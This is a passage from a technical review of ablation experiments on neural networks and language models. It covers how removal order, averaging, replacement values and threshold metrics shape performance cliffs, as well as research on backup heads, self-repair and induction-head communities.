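Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the pruning studies, in which models lost many middle and late layers with little drop in performance, used tests that hardly require a model to combine information. That would reconcile those studies with these results, and the larger losses that Shrestha and colleagues found in mathematics and coding support the explanation.

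### Fragile heads and the shape of the curve

It is less clear that the damage came from heads depending on one another. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas a random order draws heads from every layer. Middle layers might matter more for these tasks, or removing most of a layer's heads at once might be especially damaging. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report this comparison.

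The score is also only loosely connected to the model's answers. It describes how the sizes of two heads' outputs predict their next sizes, so a pair could score highly even if the answer needed neither head. Size also leaves out most of what a head contributes, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Two heads could write very different information into the residual stream with vectors of the same length.

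Measuring heads in pairs can miss dependence within larger groups. If a target is 1 whenever an odd number of three independent bits are 1, any two of the bits give no information about it, but all three determine it. A pairwise measure would show no synergy, even though the function fails as soon as one bit is lost. Measuring larger groups directly soon becomes impractical. A full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, according to Riedl and Rosas, and even GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

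Finally, greater damage is not the same as a sharper cliff. Removing important heads first does more harm than removing heads at random, whether those heads work together or separately. Strong synergy should shorten the flat stretch before the cliff, as AND wiring does, so a long flat stretch requires either that the first heads removed are dispensable or that the network has enough spare capacity to absorb their loss.

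## The case that the measurement makes the cliff

The cause of a cliff may lie in the experiment rather than inside the network, where the explanations so far place it. A researcher chooses which parts to remove first, what to replace them with, how to score the output and whether to average over runs. If those choices cause the cliff, changing them should move, create or remove it even when the trained network stays the same.

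### One network, several removal orders

Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, attacked six networks in four different orders. Two of the networks came from real data, on physicists who had written papers together and on Internet traffic. The other four came from computer models, with 1,500 nodes each and a mean degree of about 6. The team ranked nodes by degree or by betweenness, and either kept the starting ranking throughout or recalculated it after every removal. A node's betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it:

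betweenness(*i*) = Σ (shortest paths from *s* to *t* through *i* ÷ all shortest paths from *s* to *t*)

where the sum covers every pair of nodes *s* and *t*.

Recalculation matters because each removal changes the importance of the nodes that remain. Suppose two nodes join the halves of a network and share the paths between them. If one goes, every path between the halves must run through the other, whose betweenness roughly doubles. A recalculated ranking moves that node to the top, while a fixed ranking leaves it where it was. (Repeated searches can expose backups in a trained network for the same reason.)

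Recalculated orders usually did more damage, as Holme and colleagues expected. A clear exception was a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long-range. After about a quarter of its nodes were removed, the recalculated degree order had done less damage than the other three orders. Nearly all the nodes in that network start with about six links, so degree hardly distinguishes them.

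The team also removed links instead of nodes, and one result looks just like redundancy running out. In the random graph, they removed the links between the best-connected nodes first, recalculating the degrees each time. The giant component stayed almost the same size until about 70 per cent of the links were gone, then shrank very quickly. Percolation theory predicts that removing 70 per cent of the links at random would have left only about 73 per cent of the nodes in the giant component.

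The long flat stretch comes from the order of removal. Removing links between well-connected nodes first thins out the dense parts of the network but leaves many of the bridges, the links whose loss would split it. The remaining links form long chains that still connect nearly all the nodes. Connecting 1,500 nodes takes at least 1,499 links, about a third of the original 4,500, so the giant component lasted about as long as possible. But the same order was among the most harmful on the team's other score, the average of 1 divided by the distance between two nodes.

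Almeira, Billoni and Perotti (2019), in *Scaling of percolation transitions on Erdös-Rényi networks under centrality-based attacks*, removed nodes in the same four orders from random graphs with a mean degree of 5. The table shows where the giant component disappeared, with the theoretical value for random removal.

| Removal order | Recalculated betweenness | Recalculated degree | Fixed degree | Fixed betweenness | Random |
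|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes removed at the threshold | 30% | 34% | 47% | 56% | 80% |

Betweenness is the most damaging of the four rankings if the researcher recalculates it and the least damaging otherwise.

The order of removal also changed how abrupt the collapse was. With recalculated betweenness, early removals did barely more damage than random ones, and then the giant component collapsed at about 30 per cent removal. The values fitted by Almeira and colleagues imply a critical exponent β of about 0.15, compared with 1 for random removal. With the lower exponent, the network has to come roughly a hundred times closer to the threshold before its giant component halves. They found the collapse consistent with a continuous transition but could not rule out a jump in an infinitely large network. Under the two fixed rankings, the exponents were consistent with those for random removal.

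### Removal order in neural networks

The order of ablation matters just as much in trained networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31. Standard training produced a concentrated network, in which about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had almost no influence on the next layer. A second training rule gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size and produced a distributed network that used nearly all 256.

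The team then removed neurons from that layer without retraining. In one test, they always removed the neuron whose removal would lower accuracy most, and counted the removals until accuracy fell below 50 per cent. In another test, they pruned the layer greedily as long as accuracy stayed at 90 per cent.

| Neurons removed, out of 256 | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful first, until accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
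| Greedy pruning, with accuracy kept at 90% | 191 | 160 |

The concentrated network can fail after losing 9 per cent of the layer or still work after losing 75 per cent, depending on the order of removal. The order also determines which network looks more robust. The distributed network withstands more of the harmful removals, but pruning can remove more neurons from the concentrated network because it has many that it hardly uses.

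Sager and colleagues also removed neurons in a fixed order, starting with those that had the largest outgoing weights, and measured average accuracy as the share removed rose from zero to 80 per cent. The concentrated network averaged 0.33 in this order and 0.67 under random removal, while the distributed network averaged 0.58 in this order and 0.77 under random removal. Because these results are averages and the greedy results are counts, comparing them does not show how much sooner the greedy search reaches the collapse than the fixed order does.

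Ranking neurons across several layers at once can itself create a cliff. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons by how much information each one's output gives about an image's class. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was trained with dropout to classify handwritten digits. When they removed its least informative neurons first, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed neurons at random, and it dropped steeply as the number removed approached 100.

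Removing the least informative neurons first took neurons almost exclusively from the first layer, because most neurons there scored lower than any neuron in the second. The cliff came where the first layer ran out of neurons, so it doesn't establish that the least informative neurons matter most. When Amjad and colleagues ranked and removed neurons within one layer at a time, losing the least informative ones usually did less harm than losing neurons at random.

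In a 500-neuron layer of a larger network, destroying classification required removing about 250 of the top-ranked neurons, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. A researcher who started from the bottom of the ranking could therefore remove about 400 neurons before seeing any harm.

If the removal order changes the curve, that is still evidence about the network, because it means that it matters which parts are gone, not just how many. In the six-unit example, the units were interchangeable, so every order gave the same curve. But the position of a cliff depends partly on the removal order, so a claim that a layer is 75 per cent redundant means little without that order.

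### Averages that hide steps

Averaging over random orders can turn sudden collapses into a gentle slope, as it did with the six units that fed one shared output unit. Suppose a layer has 100 units and the function depends on just one of them. In a random order, that unit is equally likely to be removed at any point. Performance drops from 1 to 0 all at once in every run, but the function survives *k* removals in a fraction 1 − *k*/100 of runs, so the average falls in a straight line. A network in which each unit supplies a hundredth of the output would give the same line.

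Now suppose that four of the 100 units are mutual backups, so the function fails only when all four are gone. After *k* removals, the share of runs that have failed is

*k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97)

which is about 6 per cent after 50 removals and 40 per cent after 80. The table shows the average performance in both cases.

| Units removed | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
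|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indispensable unit | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Four mutual backups | 100% | 99.9% | 94% | 77% | 60% | 35% | 19% | 0% |

With four backups, the average bends downwards over the last 50 removals, though no single run contains a slope of any kind.

Averaging cannot create a cliff. If the average falls by 40 points between two stages, at least one run must have fallen by at least that much. A steep drop in an averaged curve is therefore good evidence of steep drops in individual runs. A smooth average is weak evidence about individual runs, because averaging can hide their cliffs.

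The spread between runs helps separate these cases. If one unit is indispensable, half the runs score 1 and half score 0 after 50 removals, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If every unit supplies a hundredth of the output, all runs score 0.5 and the standard deviation is zero. Morcos and colleagues plotted the standard deviation over their ten random orders, so readers can make this check. In the node-removal experiments of Holme and colleagues, the curves for the network of physicists jump visibly where the loss of one node split the giant component. Each curve for the computer models averages about 40 networks, which would smooth out such jumps.

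Accuracy is itself an average over test inputs. If each of the 100 units is needed for a different 1 per cent of the inputs, accuracy falls in a straight line in every run, even though the network loses the correct answer to each input in a single step.

### The value that replaces a missing part

When part of a network is removed, its output must be replaced with some value, because later parts still take it as input. Zero is the most common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

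*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) separates two kinds of damage caused by ablation: the network loses the information the ablated part provided, and later layers receive values outside the range they normally handle. Only the loss of information reflects what the part contributed.

Replacing units with zero can produce a cliff even when the units carry no information about the input. Suppose 100 units always output 1, and a later unit works only if their total is at least 60. If a researcher replaces the units with zero one at a time, the later unit works through 40 removals and fails at the 41st, as if the network had run out of spare units. If the researcher instead replaces each unit with its average, which is also 1, the later unit still gets the total it needs and the curve stays flat.

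Replacing activations with zero probably helps create the cliff seen when super weights are ablated. The huge activations these weights produce barely vary with the input, so replacing them with their averages should do far less harm than replacing them with zero.

Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons (single entries of the heads' outputs) in four models to compare several replacement values. One was the neuron's most common activation. They got others by feeding the language models random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, and copying the resulting activations. The table gives Mistral-7B's next-token prediction accuracy, which was 60.1 per cent before ablation.

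| Neurons ablated | Most common value | Average | Zero | Random characters | Random tokens | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| 90% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 4.1% |

The three constant values give almost the same result, but activations copied from unrelated text do far more damage at the halfway point. Most of that extra damage must come from the replacement values. However, copying from unrelated text is a harsher test than usual, because researchers normally copy activations from a prompt that closely resembles the original.

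Studies disagree about which replacement value does the least damage. In Mistral-7B, the average did slightly less damage than zero, and Amjad and colleagues found the same in a few of their small classifiers. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues tested, the average did significantly more damage than zero. One possible reason is that the units in those image classifiers output zero whenever their summed input is negative, so later layers often receive zero but may rarely receive the average. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the classifiers that Amjad and colleagues tested have the same kind of unit.

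Which replacement for ablated activations does the least damage can also depend on whether damage is measured by accuracy or loss. When 90 per cent of the attention neurons were ablated in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, setting their activations to zero left the highest accuracy, at 11.2 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for using activations from random tokens. But the random-token activations gave the lowest loss, at 11.3 nats compared with 13.0 for zero.

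### A circuit that scores above 100 per cent or below zero

The replacement value matters even more when researchers replace most of the network. They usually do this to test a circuit, a small set of parts that they think carries out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the published circuit for the Mary and John example in GPT-2 small. The score is the ablated model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the intact model's preference. The original paper reported a score of 87 per cent, replacing ablated activations with average ones.

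When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole parts, the score rose, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. Copying activations from other prompts instead of using averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit on its own gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than averaging first.

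They explain part of this with a tiny transformer that outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. Its builders compiled it from a known program, so its true circuit is known. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input preserves the positions and makes the connection appear unnecessary, while setting the activation to zero erases them and makes it appear essential.

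Both results are correct, but they measure different things. In the Mary and John example, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing a part's output with zero to find the parts that make the model output a name at all, and with an average to find the parts that determine which name. A cliff that appears with zero but not with averages may therefore mark the loss of something the model needs for every input.

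*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares removing only a circuit with keeping only that circuit in the same model. Removing only the circuit gave results within seven points of one another, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or resampled values. Keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with averages and 3 per cent with resampled values. An ablation curve moves from the first case towards the second as more of the model is removed, so a late cliff falls where the choice of replacement value matters most.

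### Scores with a threshold

A multiple-choice question counts as correct if the right option has the highest score, however small its lead. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the lead shrinks, then drop when the lead runs out. Suppose question *i* starts with a lead of *m*ᵢ and every removal reduces all leads by the same amount *d*. After *k* removals,

accuracy = share of questions with *m*ᵢ > *kd*

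The shape of the curve then depends entirely on how the leads varied at the start. Suppose each removal lowers every lead by 0.1 in two networks. In the first, all the leads start between 4.5 and 5.5, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent for 44 removals and reaches zero by the 55th. In the second, the leads start evenly spread between 0 and 10, so accuracy falls in a straight line over 100 removals.

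Huang gives an example of how accuracy can miss damage. GPT-2 small scored 99.5 per cent on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average. From the intact model's average of −0.83, that is a fall in probability from about 44 to 29 per cent. Accuracy does not change as long as the right word still ranks first. On an arithmetic task where the model already scored 0.0 per cent, accuracy could not fall, but log-probability still could.

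Researchers have a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Some think the abilities really do appear suddenly, while others argue that all-or-nothing scores make steady improvement look like a jump.

Perplexity can create a cliff without any threshold, because it is the exponential of the loss. If the loss starts at 2 nats and each removal adds 0.5, perplexity is about 7 at the start, 90 after five removals and 1,097 after ten. On a plot tall enough to include the last value, the first five removals look almost flat and the rest look like a collapse, although each removal raised the loss by the same amount.

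Two metrics can show very different amounts of damage from the same ablation. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, a factor of about 4,400. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model kept nearly three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

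Converting perplexity back to loss removes the exaggeration, but the disagreement remains because the loss still rose by 8.4 nats. OLMo-7B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 42,024 is close to what it would get by giving every token the same probability. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still pick the best of four fixed answers when its ability to generate text has badly deteriorated. The test compares the answers only with one another, so damage that makes all four less likely by the same factor doesn't change which one the model picks.

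### Cliffs that survive a change of method

Other collapses appear in every score. Subramanian and colleagues ran the same tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and added Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 to infinite | 80.3% to 25.6% | 75.3% to 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 to infinite | 80.8% to 25.1% | 73.9% to 48.2% |

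After losing one to three weights, both models scored at about chance on both tests. Neither the exponential in perplexity nor a threshold in accuracy can explain a collapse this complete.

Numerical precision and the choice of input do not explain such collapses either. Qin and colleagues got almost identical results when they masked their critical neurons at three levels of precision, and they found the same three neurons with 16 different passages. Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 passages they tried. They did not remove the weights separately for each passage, so this result shows only that the spikes are stable.

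An ablation's effect can also stay large when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Replacing the heads' outputs with zero lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3 points. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Gong and colleagues likewise found that their ranking of backup heads stayed stable whether the replacement was zero, averages, resampled activations or random noise with matching averages and spread.

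These comparisons measure the size of the loss after a single ablation, not the shape of a whole curve. The best evidence on curves comes from Pochinkov and colleagues. In RoBERTa, the curves for setting neurons to zero, to their average and to their most common value stayed very close together until about 75 per cent of the attention neurons were ablated, and became noisier after that.

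## Whether the flat stretch before a cliff shows backups

Performance can stay flat before a cliff because the removed parts were idle or because backups took over. Research on self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly offset the effect of removing an earlier one, adds another possibility. A later part may have been counteracting the earlier part, and it does so less once the earlier part is removed. Performance then drops less than expected, even though no backup has taken over.

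### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by knocking out the name movers in the Mary and John example. The same year, McGrath and colleagues ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and found that other layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda followed in 2024 with what Ahmad and colleagues call the most systematic study of self-repair. They traced part of the self-repair to normalisation, which amplifies the remaining signal if removing a head shrinks the residual stream. They traced another part to a few late feed-forward neurons that normally offset an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

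Self-repair makes it harder to score each part's importance separately. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a standard test of whether an explanation is faithful assumes that removing a part has the same effect whatever other parts are present. That assumption is false for parts that can replace each other.

### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

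Gong and colleagues proposed a way round this problem in July 2026, which they call conditional co-ablation. It measures each part twice, with and without the parts it might be covering for:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small.
2. Remove each other head on its own from the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the whole primary set, and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
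4. With the primary set still missing, remove each other head again, and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

A head whose removal changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 in the model without the primary set scores 0.8. A head whose removal changes it by 2 both times scores 0, although it matters more. The measure of change covers the scores of all possible next tokens, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes 283 model runs on each prompt.

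Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight known backups. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best attribution method, which estimates each head's effect from gradients in the intact model, scored 0.665. Step 4 without the subtraction scored 0.758, because it also ranks heads highly if they were important from the start.

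Much of this advantage comes from comparing two states of the model rather than from the particular measure. When the researchers applied the same gradient method before and after removing the name movers, the difference scored 0.938. The score also depends heavily on the choice of primary set. The researchers searched for sets of three wrong heads that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removal, and rankings based on those sets scored only about 0.40.

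Even a score of 0.941 doesn't cleanly separate the backups from other heads. Only four of the eight backups ranked among the top eight heads, and six ranked among the top 20.

To check that the backups contribute to the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The right name's margin over the wrong one fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response to the removal helps preserve the answer.

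The team also tested whether adding the top-ranked heads makes a circuit more complete. They replaced each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, then measured how much the margin fell when they removed the name movers. Incompleteness is the difference between that fall and the fall in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.50 after they added eight random heads, and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads instead. Adding the eight heads that ranked highest on step 4 alone reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. So a more complete circuit is weak evidence that the added heads are backups.

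The evidence from other models is weaker still, because no one has identified their backup heads. Gong and colleagues tested eight models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the four heads that contributed most to continuing the sequence, along with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, by a factor of 6.7 on average. When the best gradient method chose the ten heads, using only the intact model, the average factor was 6.9. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage over attribution in GPT-2 small therefore did not carry over to these models, and the test shows only that the chosen heads matter for the task.

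### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that in self-repair, later parts respond to an earlier part's signal in the same fixed way whether the model is intact or damaged. On their account, ablation changes the strength of the signal but does not switch any part on.

They tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the model's answer.

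The dose, λ, is the strength of the core's signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, gives no hint of which statement the model is reading. If a researcher replaces the activation with a value *v*, the dose on the true statement is

λ = (*v* − 4) ÷ 2

where 2 is half the gap between the two activations. Leaving the neuron alone gives a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and swapping in its value from the false statement gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −2, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict harder than the false statement itself would. The dose therefore depends on the replacement value, and it also varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, replacing one of the name movers with its average put 40 per cent of the prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to +1, the natural range of the signal.

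A later part's contribution to the right verdict then follows a straight line:

*E* = own + *γ*λ

*E* is how far the margin falls when the researcher replaces that part's value with its value on the partner statement. The term "own" is the part's contribution at a dose of zero, which comes from sources other than the core's signal. The slope, *γ*, is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a positive slope a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

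One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B has an own term of −1.79, which is its contribution at a dose of 0, and a slope of −1.16. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, it contributes −2.95 and so works strongly against the right verdict. At a dose of −1 it contributes −0.63. If a researcher saw only the values at +1 and −1, the 2.3-point gain in margin after the damage to the core would look like repair. On the dose account, the margin rises because the neuron receives less of the signal it opposes.

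Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later neurons and other directions of activity, and report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The researchers chose each direction because it promotes or suppresses words about truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different in the rest of the network.

The figure of 68 is also limited evidence for straight lines, because the test behind it checks only whether the slope differs reliably from zero. Predictions at new doses are better evidence. The team fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points predicted the new results more accurately, although the curvature was slight. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight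 within the natural range, but the experiment doesn't establish its exact form.

The weights provide some evidence that the connection existed before any ablation. The researchers used only the weights to measure how closely the vector the core writes to the residual stream matches the vectors each later part reads. Parts with a closer match had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the match predicted the size of a part's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, and it does not distinguish a relay from a counterweight.

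### How far the two accounts overlap

Both groups found that normalisation explains little of their results. When Gong and colleagues stopped normalisation from rescaling the stream, the backups' effect still grew 81 per cent as much. Ahmad and colleagues checked three neurons and put the share due to rescaling at 4.5 per cent at most, but they changed the core's signal rather than deleting it, and deletion may cause more rescaling.

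Both accounts also cover the name movers in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of them and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. They class five of the seven as backups. The steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, belongs to a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

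A head can be both a dormant backup in the sense of Gong and colleagues and a counterweight in the sense of Ahmad and colleagues, because the definition of a counterweight concerns only the slope. Suppose a head has an own term of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5. It contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 1 at a dose of −1, so it never opposes the right answer.

Gong and colleagues also report measurements that fit a gradual response. They weakened all three name movers in stages and measured how much removing a backup lowered the margin at each stage, averaged over the eight backups.

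| Name movers weakened by | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before removing a backup | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Further loss from removing a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance grows by almost the same amount at every stage, with no sign that they switch on at a particular point. But this is an average, so individual heads could still switch on at different stages.

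Researchers still disagree about parts that are silent and unconnected to the core until the damage occurs. Gong and colleagues cite one backup, head 10.6, as an example of dormancy. Its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head. The two results may be compatible, because Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the three name movers and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution. When they used a different reference for the measurements, all ten heads had reliable slopes. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out parts that become active only under ablation.

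The two methods can also pick out different parts. Conditional co-ablation looks for effects that grow in magnitude. The Qwen neuron's contribution shrinks from −2.95 to −0.63, so a ranking by growth would tend to put it near the bottom, even though it restores 2.3 points of margin.

Released opposition of this kind seems to matter in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues added up each group of heads' direct contribution to the right name.

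| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The known backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest came from heads whose combined effect had been against the right answer. Some of those heads may be unidentified backups, but the change of sign suggests that part of the compensation came from a reduction in that opposing effect. Saying that the eight known backups alone kept the fall in the margin small would therefore overstate their role.

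Under both the backup and counterweight accounts, removing one part will understate its importance, but the accounts differ on whether any of the margin remains. Suppose a core part adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight that gets its information only from that part subtracts 2, leaving 3. Removing the core part also stops the counterweight, so the margin falls to zero, a drop of 3 rather than 5. A backup that can read the answer from elsewhere would preserve some of the margin.

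Weaker opposition from other parts can therefore soften a loss, but it can't keep the margin near its original level by itself. If the margin stays high after the removal of parts that were in use, some other part must have access to the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to have this access, since even before any removal they attend to the correct name about six times as much as other heads do.

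### What a cliff needs besides a straight line

If each part's contribution changes linearly with the amount of ablation, so does their sum. Compensation then makes the decline shallower, but the decline stays linear. A flat stretch followed by a cliff therefore requires a nonlinearity somewhere.

A researcher can also remove the compensating parts. Removing the eight backups from the intact GPT-2 small lowers the margin by 0.30, but removing them after the name movers lowers it by 1.02. The decline becomes steeper, as expected if redundancy has been exhausted, but performance does not collapse. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original margin remains, and the model still gets 71 per cent of the prompts right.

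Compensation could also reach a limit. Suppose each removal alone lowers performance by 1 point, but the remaining parts restore 0.9 points each time until they have restored a total of 4.5. The net loss is then 0.1 points for each of the first five removals and 1 point for each later one. The curve becomes ten times steeper although no part has switched on or off.

Ahmad and colleagues found such a limit, but only outside the signal's natural range. The table compares the Qwen neuron's measured contribution with its fitted line and also lists the whole model's margin. All values are averages over true and false statements.

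| Dose | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's contribution, measured | −2.9 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Neuron's contribution, from the line | −3.0 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Margin of the whole model | 9.4 | 4.2 | −2.4 | −7.9 | −11.7 |

Beyond a dose of −1, the neuron's contribution first rises faster than the line and then levels off. The model's margin falls fastest between −1 and −3, by 3.3 points per unit of dose compared with 2.6 before, and more slowly after that. Saturation therefore did not produce a cliff here, although it can in principle. These doses also force the core further towards the wrong verdict rather than removing more parts.

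The rest of the network may also stop responding linearly once its activations are far enough from normal. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how language models handle damaged prompts, such as questions with words missing. They moved a model's internal state in steps from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the damaged one, and at each step compared the change in the output with a linear prediction.

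For a quarter of the distance, the prediction was close whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Over the full distance, the errors were several times larger when the model failed. This fits a network that absorbs small disturbances smoothly and behaves less predictably under large ones. But Garg and Beck damaged the input rather than the network, and their comparison doesn't show that the departure from a straight line caused the failures.

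A threshold at the output can produce a cliff without any backups. In all four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the average margin changed sign between doses of −1 and −3. Accuracy could therefore drop sharply over that interval even if the margin, and every component contributing to it, changed smoothly.

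## Redundant parts that share a narrow channel

Backup parts can preserve a function only if their output reaches the parts that need it. Suppose ten attention heads all write the same answer into the residual stream along a single direction, and any one of them writes enough for later layers to read. Removing any nine heads does no harm, but deleting the direction cuts off all ten. The redundant heads share a bottleneck, as in the toy network where six interchangeable units feed one output unit.

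Conversely, one head may write ten copies of the answer into different entries of the stream, and later layers can use any copy. Deleting nine of those entries is then harmless, but removing the head removes all ten copies and the function fails. A function can therefore look redundant or fragile depending on what the researcher removes.

### Mapping which heads can reach which

Induction heads are attention heads that let a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

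In August 2026, a new method located the heads around this copying ability without running the model on any text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the weights to measure how well each part can read what each earlier part writes. If *W* is the matrix through which a part writes to the residual stream and *R* is the matrix through which a later part reads from it, their coupling is

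*C* = ‖*RW*‖ ÷ (‖*R*‖ × ‖*W*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product *RW* describes what gets through from writer to reader, and dividing by the two sizes puts every pair on a scale from 0 to 1. *C* is high when the writer's strongest directions are also those the reader amplifies most. For two neurons, each with a single direction, *C* is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign.

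If the directions were unrelated, *C*² would average 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, where *d* is 768, that corresponds to a *C* of about 0.04. In the seven trained models that Wang mapped, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, some far above it and others far below.

Wang then linked heads in GPT-2 small that had exceptionally strong couplings and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads. A coupling shows that two parts could communicate, but not that they do so on a given text. It is still more informative than a connection through the residual stream alone.

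### Removing heads, neurons and directions

To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model cannot predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying the first. The copying score, 12.4 nats in GPT-2 small, is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The table shows how much of this score each model lost when Wang replaced heads with their average outputs or deleted two directions from the residual stream.

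| Model | Heads in community | Five main induction heads | Whole community | Random heads from the same layers | Two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 81.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 95.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 85.9% |

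Removing the five main induction heads from GPT-2 medium or large barely reduces copying, so other heads must be able to do the same job. In GPT-2 medium, most of those substitutes are in the same community as the main five, since removing all 47 heads in that community destroys nearly all the copying.

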